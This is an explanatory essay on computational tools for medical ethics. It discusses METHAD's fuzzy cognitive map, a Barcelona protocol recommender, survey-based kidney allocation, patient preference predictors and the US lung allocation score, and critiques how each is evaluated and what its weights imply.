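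It can also measure how much the experts disagree by calculating entropy, which is 0 if they all choose the same term and rises as their answers spread out. If three of six experts call a link strong, two call it moderate and one calls it weak, the entropy is about 1.46. A team of ethicists could use this to show which moral weights they disagree about most, whereas weights found by a genetic algorithm include no record of disagreement.

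METHAD's design appeals to its builders mainly because people can inspect it. Deep neural networks, which are much larger and often used to interpret medical images, are made of nodes that usually have no meaning a person can read. In METHAD, an ethicist can look up the link between capacity and autonomy and object if it is negative. METHAD's network is also small enough to learn from relatively few cases, which matters because experts have to code and label each one by hand.

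### The mistake about competent refusals

METHAD's early recommendations mostly agreed with the textbooks and the ethics team, but it did badly on cases where competent patients refused very beneficial treatment. Its scores for these cases were consistently 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the labels. A case labeled 0 could therefore score as high as 0.6, which counts as a recommendation to treat the patient by force.

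Meier (2026), in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*, explained that the program had failed because its training cases included too few refusals for it to learn that a refusal can override the medical benefit. Patients usually want treatments that bring large benefits at little risk, so in the vast majority of cases the patient's wishes and the medical benefit favored the same decision.

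The three-node network shows why this happens. When a patient accepts treatment, the refusal node is 0, and 0 times any weight is 0, so the correct weight for a refusal can't be learned from that case. If 95 of 100 training cases are like this, the weight depends entirely on the other five, and the algorithm can make large errors on those five while keeping a low average error across the whole set.

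Meier and colleagues reduced the problem by adding variations of cases in which autonomy decides the outcome. This is sensible, but it weakens the claim that the program learns its moral weights from ethics committees. The more variations the team adds, the more heavily the program will weigh autonomy, so the team partly sets that weight itself by choosing how many to add.

The team could also see the mistake because most ethicists agree about competent refusal. If the program made a similar mistake about treating very premature babies, where the right answer is often in dispute, its recommendation might look like one more reasonable opinion, and nobody would know to add more cases.

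Programmers can look for some errors before a program gives any advice. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) models ethical decisions as fuzzy rules, in which a statement such as "the risk is high" can be partly true. It then checks the rules with fuzzy Petri nets, which are diagrams for tracing how one rule leads to another, and tries the approach on a medical case. This kind of check can find rules that conflict, but a consistent set of rules can pass it and still give autonomy too little weight.

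ChatGPT made a related mistake in 2023, when Rahimzadeh and colleagues asked it about a woman in labour who refuses a caesarean section that doctors think she and her baby need. It went through the four principles one by one. According to Meier, its answer implied that overriding the woman to protect her own life would be ethically equivalent to overriding her to protect the baby's life as well. Most of the dilemma lies in the difference between the two. He cautions that one model's faults do not show that later models share them, and chatbots have changed a great deal since 2023.

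### How often METHAD agreed with the ethicists

The database contained 69 cases. Meier and colleagues used threefold cross-validation. They divided the cases into three parts, trained the program on two and tested it on the third, and repeated this until each part had served once as the test. They kept the mix of case types the same throughout. Because the genetic algorithm involves chance, they trained ten models for each of the three splits and averaged the results.

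They measured success by agreement, the percentage of cases in which the output and the label fall on the same side of 0.5, and by mean error, the average distance between the two. These measures can diverge because the labels are also numbers from 0 to 1. An output of 0.45 counts as a disagreement if the label is 0.6, although they are only 0.15 apart, while an output of 0.55 counts as an agreement if the label is 1, although they are 0.45 apart.

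| Type of case | Cases | Agreement in training | Agreement in testing | Mean error in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's refusal of treatment | 11 | 100% | 92% | 0.18 |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 95% | 83% | 0.17 |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 94% | 81% | 0.22 |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 97% | 75% | 0.23 |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 82% | 68% | 0.25 |
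| Futile treatment | 9 | 87% | 60% | 0.32 |
| Mental health | 3 | 68% | 27% | 0.30 |
| All cases | 69 | 92% | 75% | 0.23 |

The mean error was 0.11 in training and 0.23 in testing. *A Fuzzy-Cognitive-Maps Approach to Decision-Making in Medical Ethics* (Hein, Meier and colleagues, 2022), the technical paper on METHAD, concludes that the model approximates the ethicists' answers "fairly well". Meier considers 75% agreement good for a pilot study but says clinical use would require much higher agreement.

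The program succeeded on some cases that need more than a simple rule. In one, a ten-year-old with leukaemia was suffering badly from chemotherapy, and the parents wanted to stop. The treatment was very effective and the outlook was good, so METHAD recommended continuing, as the ethicists did. In another, a patient with limited capacity asked for a treatment that was unlikely to extend her life and would probably make it worse. The output initially reflected her wishes, but the final output was against the treatment.

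The gap between 92% and 75% suggests that the program partly memorised its training cases. In each model, 54 weights were fitted to 46 cases, two-thirds of the 69, and whatever variations the team had made of them. With so many weights, a model can match accidental features of its examples that do not recur in new ones. Meier and colleagues say that such a gap is expected with small datasets and that the program would need hundreds more cases.

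More data may not help equally with every kind of case. METHAD matched the labels in only 82% of the pregnancy and abortion cases it was trained on, which suggests that its inputs leave out something that mattered to the ethicists. Its questions concern one patient, while decisions about pregnancy often depend on the interests of the foetus too. If no input records those interests, the program cannot learn how much weight to give them, even with more training cases.

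We can conclude very little from the mental health result, because there were only three such cases. With one in each test set and ten models for each split, the program made 30 attempts, so 27% means about eight correct answers. The overall figure of 75% is also imprecise, with a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points either way for 69 cases.

### What 75% agreement is worth

Meier and colleagues do not report how many of the labels favoured treatment, which makes METHAD's 75% agreement hard to judge. If 70% did, a program that always recommended treatment would score 70% without any moral reasoning, and METHAD's score would be a small improvement. If the labels were evenly divided, the same program would score 50%, and METHAD's 75% would be much more impressive.

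They do not compare METHAD with a second group of ethicists either. A program that agreed with one experienced committee on 75% of these cases would be nearly as good a guide to its judgments as a second committee that agreed with it on 80%, but a poor guide if the two committees agreed on 98%.

The project's own ethics team also supplied some of the labels, and the project chose the 20 questions, decided which nodes to link and entered the values for each case. Many of those values require judgement. Someone who knows that a textbook opposes a treatment might unintentionally rate the patient's expected quality of life a little lower, which would make the case easier for the program. Meier and colleagues recognise that people can interpret the inputs differently and that bias can enter at this stage. In a better test, one group would enter the facts and another would independently provide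 the labels.

An earlier plan for the project would have avoided part of this difficulty. According to *METHAD*, a project page from the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI) in Munich, the project was to use test cases where people agree on which solutions are permissible. Such cases are a fairer test of whether the program works, but they are also the cases where a hospital least needs advice.

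Meier and colleagues also do not say directly whether the scores come from before or after they corrected the mistake about refusals, but after seems more likely. The mean test error for refusals was 0.18, among the lowest of any type. If competent refusals had still come out 0.3 to 0.6 too high, the mean error would probably have been higher, unless most of the 11 cases were refusals of some other kind.

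The correction raises a further problem, because the team made its variations by changing a single value in an existing case. For example, the original patient might refuse a transfusion with a 2% risk of side effects, while in the variation the risk is 5%. If the program is trained on one version and tested on the other, it can get the answer right by matching it to a nearly identical case. Researchers usually prevent this by keeping all versions of a case in the same set, either training or test.

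Meier and colleagues say that they balanced the splits by case type, but this does not prevent variations of the same case from ending up in both the training and test sets. They do not say whether they kept the variations together. A note in their article refers to the "initial training dataset", so the 69 cases may be the originals without any variations. Even then, a variation of a test case could have been among the training examples. This matters most for refusals, because the team added variations specifically to improve results on them, and they have the highest agreement in the table. The 92% may be accurate, but it does not prove that METHAD has learned to respect refusals in general.

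These problems did not undermine the researchers' aim, which was to test whether a program could learn from examples to give reasonable recommendations at all. On most types of case, it did better than chance. The researchers suggested using it to teach students, or to give patients and relatives informal guidance in cases that would not go to a committee. In 2026, Meier still held that real decisions are best left to people for now. His ideal tool would combine METHAD's definite score with a chatbot's explanation in words, though he warns that the reasons a chatbot gives may not be what produced its answer.

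### The Barcelona protocol recommender

METHAD reduces every case to one number, which requires setting how much autonomy counts against beneficence. In *Towards Automating the Design of Value-Aligned Clinical Protocols* (2025), Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues in Barcelona propose the Bioethical Protocol Recommender, a program that leaves this decision to the user. A clinical protocol is a standard set of instructions for treating a certain kind of patient.

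The program first learns how clinicians understand each principle. Each training example consists of a patient's condition, an action, the resulting condition, and a score from −1 to 1 for each of the four principles. A score is positive if the action promotes the principle, negative if the action works against it, and 0 if the action has no effect on it. The program uses these examples to estimate how any available action would score for a new patient.

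These labels record a narrower judgment than METHAD's. Two doctors may disagree about whether to transfuse an unwilling patient but agree that doing so would violate her autonomy. A program that assesses only autonomy can use both doctors' answers, but METHAD needs a label for whether to treat.

The recommender compares actions on each principle separately instead of adding the four scores together. It rules out an action only if some alternative is at least as good on every principle and better on at least one. The remaining actions form the Pareto front. Here is how that might work for the bleeding patient, again with invented scores.

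| Option | Beneficence | Non-maleficence | Autonomy | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuse her against her will | 0.9 | −0.3 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Give no blood but keep her comfortable | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Give no care at all | −0.9 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

On every principle, keeping her comfortable is at least as good as giving no care, so the program discards the option of no care. A transfusion is better for beneficence and comfort care is better for autonomy, so the program keeps both and the user chooses between them.

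Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues argue that this is faithful to principlism, which does not give any principle automatic priority. It also means the designers don't have to find a weight that everybody accepts. But in the example, the program has ruled out an option that hardly anyone would defend and returned the original dilemma, including a transfusion that the law forbids. Forced treatment will stay on the list whenever it has the highest score for beneficence, because an action that is best on any one principle is never removed. To exclude forced treatment, the designers would have to add a rule that removes it before the comparison begins.

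The paper goes too far when it concludes that the resulting protocol will be aligned with all four values. By its own definition, a score below zero means an action works against a value. Forced transfusion scores −1 for autonomy and is still on the Pareto front, so an action can be on the front without respecting every principle.

The method can also hide disagreement about the scores themselves, because the program learns an expected score, which is a kind of average. Suppose half the clinicians think that persuading a reluctant patient supports her autonomy and give it +1, while the other half think it is pressure and give it −1. The average is 0, which is also the score for an action that has nothing to do with autonomy.

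Letting the user choose works best when a doctor and patient are deciding about that patient's own treatment. But when the task is to write a protocol, the program makes one action from the list obligatory for each condition a patient could be in. Whoever picks that action settles the balance between the principles for every later patient in that condition, as METHAD's weights do, although the choice is easier to see.

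The 2025 paper briefly describes the method and reports no results from hospitals. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues planned to study its effects on protocols from Hospital del Mar in Barcelona. That study could usefully report how often the method narrows the list to a single option, because a program that usually returns three or four would leave most of the choosing to its users.

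## The view that values can be learned from people's choices

METHAD and the Barcelona recommender start from principles that somebody chose in advance. Other researchers instead ask people what should happen in many specific cases, then use statistics to work out how much each feature of a case counts. Most people can say which of two patients they would give a kidney to, even if they have no theory of fair allocation.

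The philosophers Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) argue for learning values from people's choices in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*. This approach avoids having to choose between rival principles. People are better at naming the features that matter than at saying how much each should count, so their choices may be a better guide to the weights than their direct answers. The public also pays for public hospitals, which gives it some right to have its values represented there.

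### From choices to weights

Suppose researchers show 100 people two patients who need the only available kidney. The patients are alike except that one would gain an extra decade of life from it, and 73 people choose that patient. In another pair, the only difference is that one patient has a child to look after, and 62 people choose the parent. A common model adds up each patient's weighted features to get a score, s. Like METHAD, it then uses an S-shaped function, here to turn the difference between two scores into a probability:

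chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

The chance of choosing A is 50% when the scores are equal and approaches 100% as A's lead grows. A weight of 1.0 per decade reproduces the 73%, and a weight of 0.5 per child reproduces the 62%. The model can also predict choices that nobody has made. If A would gain two decades more than B, but B has three children and A has none, A's score is higher by 2 × 1.0 − 3 × 0.5 = 0.5, so about 62% of people should choose A.

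These weights also imply that one child counts as much as five years of life. No participant said this, and some might reject it. Real surveys usually vary several features at once, and software estimates the weights that best fit all the answers.

The model assumes that features simply add up, which Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg doubt. Having five children may count in a patient's favour, but perhaps not if the patient has been convicted of child abuse. A more complicated model can include exceptions like this, but it needs many more answers to estimate them.

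### The proposal for allocating kidneys

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe a surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would get a dead donor's kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read their charts and presumably liked some of them more than others. The proposed program would show him what he would probably choose under better conditions.

To build it, researchers first ask the public, doctors and hospital administrators which features should and should not affect who gets a kidney. They tidy the list, add features that philosophers consider relevant and check the result with new participants. In early surveys, almost everyone agreed that urgency, waiting time and the chance of a successful transplant should count, and the vast majority said that race, gender, religion and wealth should not. Participants disagreed about whether mental health,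 criminal records and dependants should count.

The researchers then construct pairs of patients in which the accepted features conflict. Participants choose a patient or flip a coin, and a program fits a model to each person's choices. The program can also combine these models into one for a whole group, although Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say the best way to combine them is unclear.

At this stage, the program would still copy people's mistakes. The two philosophers want it to predict what people would choose if they were informed, rational and impartial. They compare this to US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall's argument that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it.

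The researchers would correct for ignorance by giving participants different amounts of information and measuring how their choices change. They would correct for confusion by varying how many features participants see. If someone gives a feature great weight when the patients differ in nine ways but not when they differ in three, the complexity may have confused them. The researchers would correct for bias by hiding features such as race. They would also check whether black and white patients who are otherwise alike get kidneys at the same rate, because a postcode can still indicate a patient's race.

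All these corrections need judgements that can't come from a survey. Somebody has to decide which information is relevant, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that confusion can be hard to distinguish from a reasonable belief that a feature matters more in some contexts. The correction for bias is the most awkward, because one reason they give for hiding race is that most participants said it should not count, and that reason wouldn't apply in a society where most people said it should. They reply that designers could exclude such features on other grounds, but those would presumably be moral principles, and the method was supposed to avoid the need to choose any.

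### A simulated kidney exchange

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, had already tried a simpler version, without the corrections. In a kidney exchange, patients who have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors. For example, if a husband can't donate to his wife but matches a stranger, and the stranger's sister matches the wife, he can donate to the stranger and the sister can donate to his wife. Software searches many such pairs for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Several sets often tie, and the researchers used people's moral choices only to break these ties.

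The researchers first asked 100 people recruited online to name four features that a kidney policy should consider and four it should not. Age was the most popular, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, though the instructions had used age as an example. Health-related behaviour, such as diet and drug use, had 53 mentions in favour and general health had 44. Dependants came next with only 18, so the researchers kept the top three.

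They then gave each feature two possible values, which made eight imaginary patients, and asked 289 new participants to choose between every possible pair. Each score in the table is e^s in the formula above, so the chance of choosing one patient over another is the first patient's score divided by the sum of both scores.

| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health problems | How often people chose this patient | Fitted score |
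|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One drink a month | None | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Five drinks a day | None | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | One drink a month | None | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Five drinks a day | None | 24% | 0.011 |
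| 70 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

The top score is about four times the next one, but Freedman and colleagues warn that this does not make saving the top-scoring patient four times as important. The scores measure how predictably people choose one patient over another. If everyone agreed that a single extra day of life should break a tie, the two scores would be extremely far apart despite the tiny difference between the patients.

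The researchers ran 20 simulations, each covering five years of daily matching. Both the ordinary program and the new one found matches for about 62% of pairs. The ordinary program treated all eight types of patient alike, while the new one matched the top-ranked type nearly twice as often as the bottom-ranked type. This difference appeared mainly among pairs whose blood types made them hard to match, such as those with a type O patient. The new program therefore most reduced the chances of a 70-year-old heavy drinker with type O blood, although type O patients already had the poorest chances of a match.

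The exact weights made very little difference. When Freedman and colleagues replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, the program matched almost the same proportions of each type. So people would only need to agree on a ranking to break ties, and that is much easier than agreeing on exact weights. The exact weights would matter if a program could give up one transplant to save a favoured patient. The researchers ruled this out because they had never asked participants to compare different numbers of patients.

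### Whether a majority preference justifies a decision

A survey showing that most people rank heavy drinkers lower doesn't establish that a hospital should do so. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg accept that surveys can show only which features people think should count, not which ones should. Rogowski and John (2024), cited in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), argue that common ways of combining preferences may not lead to fair or socially valuable results.

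Like the doctors' labels for the intensive-care bed, the fitted weights do not record people's reasons. Some participants may have ranked the drinkers lower because they expected drinkers to damage the new kidney. Others may have thought people who harm their own health deserve less help. Better information about the medical facts would probably change only the first group's answers, but the program combines both groups' answers into the same weight.

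Combining answers can also exaggerate the majority's influence. In a survey by Boerstler and colleagues, respondents split 53% to 47% over which of two patients should get a kidney. A program that always follows the majority would choose the same patient every time, so the views of the 47% would have no effect on such decisions. A lottery weighted 53 to 47 would reflect the disagreement better, but it would give some kidneys to the patient most people ranked lower.

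Defenders reply that the alternatives are no more democratic. According to Freedman and colleagues, committees set the weights in most working kidney exchanges, often in an opaque and improvised way. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also treat the program's output only as evidence about what is right and leave the decision to the surgeon. Leaving the decision to the surgeon is a reasonable defence of a program that gives a doctor a second opinion, but it is less convincing for an exchange, where software chooses among thousands of possible swaps and nobody can reconsider each one.

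### Whether people would choose the same way again

Most surveys of this kind question each person only once. Boerstler and colleagues ran two studies, with 30 and 82 participants, that asked people about the same pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order in which the information appeared. When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, participants in the second study repeated their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On controversial pairs, participants in the two studies departed from their usual answer about 10–18% of the time on average.

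In one controversial pair, A would gain 25 years and had waited five, while B would gain 20 years, had waited seven and could work longer hours afterwards. People changed their answers more often on pairs they found difficult and on pairs they took longer to answer.

This instability limits how accurate any program can be. If someone gives her usual answer to a pair 86% of the time, a program that always predicts that answer will be wrong 14% of the time. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a small neural network fitted to 20 of one person's choices predicted about 82% of that person's decisions. The studies used different questions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but 82% may be fairly close to the limit. Showing the same 20 choices to large language models did little or nothing to improve their predictions.

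*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that models of participants whose choices were unstable became less accurate over time. Some participants had started to consider fewer features. A developer would need to know why the choices changed. If the changes are random slips, averaging many answers will remove most of them. If a participant changed her mind after more thought, her latest answers are the ones to use, but if she got bored and began to ignore features, her earlier answers may be better. The choices alone often won't show which of these happened.

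### Predicting what one patient would want

The objection about majorities is weaker when a decision mainly affects one patient. Suppose the bleeding patient arrives unconscious and has left no advance directive. In many countries, a surrogate must then make the decision she would have made, a standard known as substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have chosen and a normative claim that doctors should act on the answer.

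A program can try to predict what a patient would choose without deciding what is right. METHAD's designers similarly tried to predict what an ethics committee would advise. But a committee can be wrong about what a patient should do, whereas a competent adult's refusal is legally binding even if it is unwise. Doctors therefore have much more reason to base treatment on an accurate prediction of the patient's own choice, as long as people accept that doctors should follow it.

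In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a program of this kind, called a patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, they wanted to survey many people about their background, health, attitudes and experiences, and about what treatment they would want in imagined situations. The program would compare an incapacitated patient with these people and estimate what she would most likely choose.

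Critics objected that the wishes of similar people are not the patient's own. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, a group that includes Rid and Wendler, responded with a personalised version in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). They would further train a large language model on material from or about the patient, such as emails, health records and questionnaire answers. By April 2026 they had not yet completed and tested a detailed prototype (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*).

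### How accurate the predictions are

The factual question of what a patient would have wanted has an answer in principle, but doctors can rarely check it, because she may die or, if she recovers, the illness may have changed what she wants. Researchers therefore ask mentally competent people what they would want in an imagined situation, and compare their answers with what a relative or a program predicted.

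Surrogates do poorly on such tests. Even close relatives are rarely right more than 68% of the time, according to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), which cites a 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* claims that surrogates are no more reliable than chance, but this is hard to reconcile with the 68% figure if there are only two options, since random guesses would then be right half the time.

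The first predictor trained with machine learning did slightly better. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), from the Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine, describes a test of three models on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. The models predicted whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One used only demographic facts, another used information that a hospital would probably have on record, and a third added details of personal preferences. The best accuracy was 70.6%.

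The lead over 68% means little, because that figure comes from other studies that asked different questions. The comparison with the participants' own partners is more informative: all three models predicted the same people's answers better than the partners did. But the test covered only one treatment, and the best model was still wrong about nearly three people in ten.

Cheng and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, found that GPT-4, a language model from 2023, predicted choices between treatments with about 70% accuracy. In a separate experiment, it was right 53% of the time after seeing five of a patient's earlier choices and 64% after ten, and further examples helped little. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, by Gonzalez, Reed and Ozdemir, appears to describe an earlier stage of the same project. Its 50 patients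 were synthetic, derived from real patients' choices about cancer care, and real people may be less consistent.

Patients also change their minds. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, a review of research on end-of-life care found that about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably. This limits how reliably relatives, advance directives and programs can represent a patient's wishes.

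As with METHAD, a good average can hide errors about the few patients who would refuse treatment. A hospital that wants to protect unusual wishes therefore needs to know how often the program identifies these patients, as well as its overall accuracy.

### Sharadin's three problems

Even if predictors became more accurate, we would still have to decide which facts they should use. *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions on Behalf of Unrepresented Patients?* (Sharadin, 2019) discusses Mr T, an 88-year-old black man whose throat cancer has spread to his brain. He can't speak or swallow, and he has no family or friends. His doctors expect him to die within six months even with a feeding tube and an opening in his windpipe, and within weeks without them. One doctor has read that black patients tend to want more treatment at the end of life, and asks whether they should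 conclude that Mr T would want these procedures.

Sharadin calls the question of which inputs a program should use the scope problem. He imagines that victims of domestic abuse are less likely to want palliative care because they wrongly believe that their suffering matters less. A program could use this pattern to make better predictions, but doctors should not act on a preference that rests on such a belief. He also imagines that a preference for basketball over American football predicts people's wishes about dying. Most patients would think it absurd for this to affect whether they live, but they might want the program to consider their religion because it is central to who they are.

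Mr T's race raises a similar difficulty. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* reports that black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust. If some patients ask for more treatment because they fear neglect, a program may treat that fear as a lasting value. It would also apply the pattern to Mr T, who may never have fit it.

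The weight problem is deciding how much each permitted input should count. Sharadin doubts that any data could show that ethnicity should always count, say, a third as much as religion for patients who are both Asian and Catholic. This seems less serious than the scope problem. If the only aim is to predict what patients want, researchers can try different weights and keep those that best predict the answers of new people. But the problem remains if a hospital also wants its predictions to be based on what was important to the patient, because the most accurate weights may count basketball more than religion.

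Well-informed people can reasonably disagree about both inputs and weights, so a hospital may have several reasonable models with conflicting predictions. Sharadin suggests giving these models equal weight and treating their predictions as independent evidence. If one model gives a 70% chance that Mr T would want the tube and another gives 40%, the simple average is 55%. If the doctors instead start from even odds and treat the predictions as independent evidence, they multiply the odds (70/30 × 40/60) and get about 61%.

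A hospital that requires 60% before it operates would get opposite recommendations from these two calculations. Models trained on the same survey also aren't independent, so multiplying the odds could make the doctors too confident. Sharadin acknowledges that someone would still have to decide which models are reasonable enough to include.

### Objections to the personalised predictor

A model trained on Mr T's own letters would depend less on his race, but Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that such a model has little use. People can read any relevant evidence in the patient's messages for themselves and see its context. Without such evidence, the model will produce a plausible answer that depends at best on what other people want.

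An example from Earp and colleagues shows why this objection is serious. They imagine a program that cites an old email in which a patient said he would never want to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate. Once someone has found the email, the program's prediction adds little. But a relative may not know the email exists or have time to search through decades of messages, and Earp and colleagues point out that a program can examine far more material than a person can remember. Marchegiani's objection is less persuasive if a program can combine many clues that are each too weak to settle the question, though nobody has yet shown that a program can do this reliably for medical decisions.

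Starke and Jox raised a different objection. They argued that respecting a patient's autonomy requires understanding her reasons, which depends on knowing her as a person. Earp and colleagues reply that it helps to know whether a patient would want treatment even if nobody knows why, and that relatives who do know the patient often predict the patient's wishes badly. They also note that Starke and Jox later developed the Swiss predictor themselves.

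Some critics say a predictor should be clearly more accurate than relatives, given its cost and the private data it needs. Earp and colleagues accept that this would make the strongest case for using one, but think a program that is only as accurate as relatives could still help patients who have none, or relieve a family of some of the burden of deciding. They would use it alongside people's judgement in most cases.

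Doctors are wary of using AI to support ethical decisions. Benzinger, Epping and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, surveyed 400 German anaesthetists and internists. As risks, 146 mentioned that decisions could be dehumanised and 55 mentioned overreliance, while 122 saw faster decisions as a benefit. Some pointed out that patients are entitled to make irrational choices, which a program might not allow for.

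Relatives seem more receptive. Most of the experienced surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* supported using a predictor if it improved accuracy. The study suggests that doctors could present the prediction as a default and follow it unless the surrogate objects. This could spare families from having to propose letting a relative die, but it would not protect patients like Mr T, who have nobody to object for them.

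## The view that a public procedure can settle the numbers

People with different values may all have grounds to follow the same moral weights if a recognised public body chooses them openly, gives its reasons and revises them when they turn out badly. Taxes are a similar case. People who lose an election usually still pay the taxes that the winners set. They may think the rate is wrong, but they accept that somebody had the authority to set it, that they had a chance to object and that a later vote could change it.

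The best-known version of this view comes from the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin, who call it accountability for reasonableness. They think a body that rations care should publish its decisions and reasons, rely only on reasons that fair-minded people would consider relevant, hear appeals, and make sure its staff follow these rules.

A survey can show which of two patients most people would give a kidney to, but it gives those who disagree no reason to accept that choice. A fair procedure can give them a reason, even if their views don't change. This argument works best for shared resources, since a hospital with one free bed needs a single rule for everyone who wants it.

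### The American lung score

In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the rules for sharing organs from dead donors. A federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees it. Lungs were the first organ to move to continuous distribution, a system OPTN (2021) designed to remove hard boundaries between groups of patients. Under the old rules, for example, patients within a fixed circle around the donor's hospital came first. Since March 2023, a computer has given every patient a composite allocation score out of 100 for each set of donor lungs, and the highest scorer should get the first offer.

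OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) sets out the original weights and the ones that replaced them in May 2026.

| Component | What earns points | Original weight | Current weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | A short expected survival over the next year without a transplant | 25% | 23.61% |
| Post-transplant outcomes | A long expected survival over the five years after a transplant | 25% | 23.61% |
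| Candidate biology | A blood type, immune system or height that few donors match | 15% | 14.17% |
| Patient access | Being under 18, or having once donated an organ | 25% | 23.61% |
| Placement efficiency | A short distance between the donor's hospital and the patient's | 10% | 15% |

Valapour describes how OPTN chose the original weights partly through several rounds of revealed preference analysis, which infers weights from people's choices. This analysis gave 15% to candidate biology and 20% to patient access. OPTN's lung committee then asked for further analysis of how different weights for urgency, survival and distance would affect patients. The final policy kept candidate biology at 15% but raised patient access to 25%, so the committee used the survey results as evidence but did not simply copy them.

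According to the Organ Donation Alliance's *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021), anyone could also use an online tool to change the weights and see imaginary patients move up or down the list. The Alliance says the score incorporates the community's feedback on priorities.

Weights are only part of the score, because OPTN also had to decide how quickly points should rise as a patient gets sicker. If a patient would probably live for d of the next 365 days without a transplant, she now gets

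waiting-list points = 23.61 × (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24

A patient who would probably die at once gets all 23.61 points, while one who would live for half the year gets only 3.9, or a sixth of them, because the curve gives most of the points to the very sickest patients. Points for survival after a transplant follow a straight line, so a patient who would live for half of the five years gets half of the points.

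The points for children have a strict age cutoff. A patient who joins the list the day before her 18th birthday gets 18.89 points for her age, and one who joins a day later gets none.

### How the new weights change the order

Suppose a donor's lungs suit two patients, Ana and Ben. Ana has blood type O and is 700 nautical miles away. She would probably live for 219 days of the next year without a transplant, and for 3.5 of the five years after one. Ben has blood type A and is 40 nautical miles away. He is less urgent, because he would probably live for 292 days of the next year without a transplant. He would live for 4.2 of the five years after one. Both are adults who have never donated an organ, and neither gets points for height or immune system.

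| Component | Ana, original score | Ben, original score | Ana, current score | Ben, current score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | 2.7 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Post-transplant outcomes | 17.5 | 21.0 | 16.5 | 19.8 |
| Blood type | 5.0 | 0.3 | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| Placement efficiency | 7.9 | 10.0 | 8.3 | 14.8 |
| Total | 33.1 | 32.2 | 32.1 | 35.8 |

Ana gets the first offer under the original score, and Ben gets it under the current one, although nothing about either patient has changed. On its own, raising the weight of distance from 10% to 15% would have put Ben ahead by only 0.3 points. The rest of his 3.7-point lead comes from a new distance scale, which OPTN introduced at the same time. On that scale, points fall steeply between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles.

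### Changing the weights before asking the public

OPTN gave distance more weight because the organisations that place organs were increasingly skipping patients on the list. HRSA had found that this practice, called allocation out of sequence, became more common after lungs moved to the new score. OPTN's board expected shorter journeys and fewer hospitals at the top of each list to make the official order easier to follow. It approved the change as an emergency action in November 2025, and OPTN's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* confirms that the new weights apply.

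The public could comment only afterwards. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, says the medical experts on OPTN's lung committee had unanimously opposed the change and feared that more of the most urgent patients would die while waiting. The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation also objected that OPTN had not shown that the remedy would work.

There was some evidence for these fears. RT, a trade magazine on respiratory care, reported a study estimating that the change would affect nearly 24% of the highest-priority patients and that people with blood type O would be among those who lost priority. RT had earlier reported that under the original score, patients in the top 5% for urgency were three times less likely to die on the waiting list than under the rules before 2017.

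In public comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, an anonymous transplant physician wrote that closer scrutiny had reduced out-of-sequence offers before the weights changed. Another commenter, Neeraj Sinha, pointed out that OPTN took almost six months to implement its emergency measure, which suggests it had time to consult first.

The change partly meets each standard of the ideal procedure, which is authorised, open and revisable. The board had the authority to make the change and published every formula. The change also expires after 12 months unless the board adopts it permanently, amends it or replaces it. Comments closed on 3 July 2026, but consulting people after a rule takes effect is a poor substitute for asking them first, since patients who lose an offer in the meantime can't get it back.

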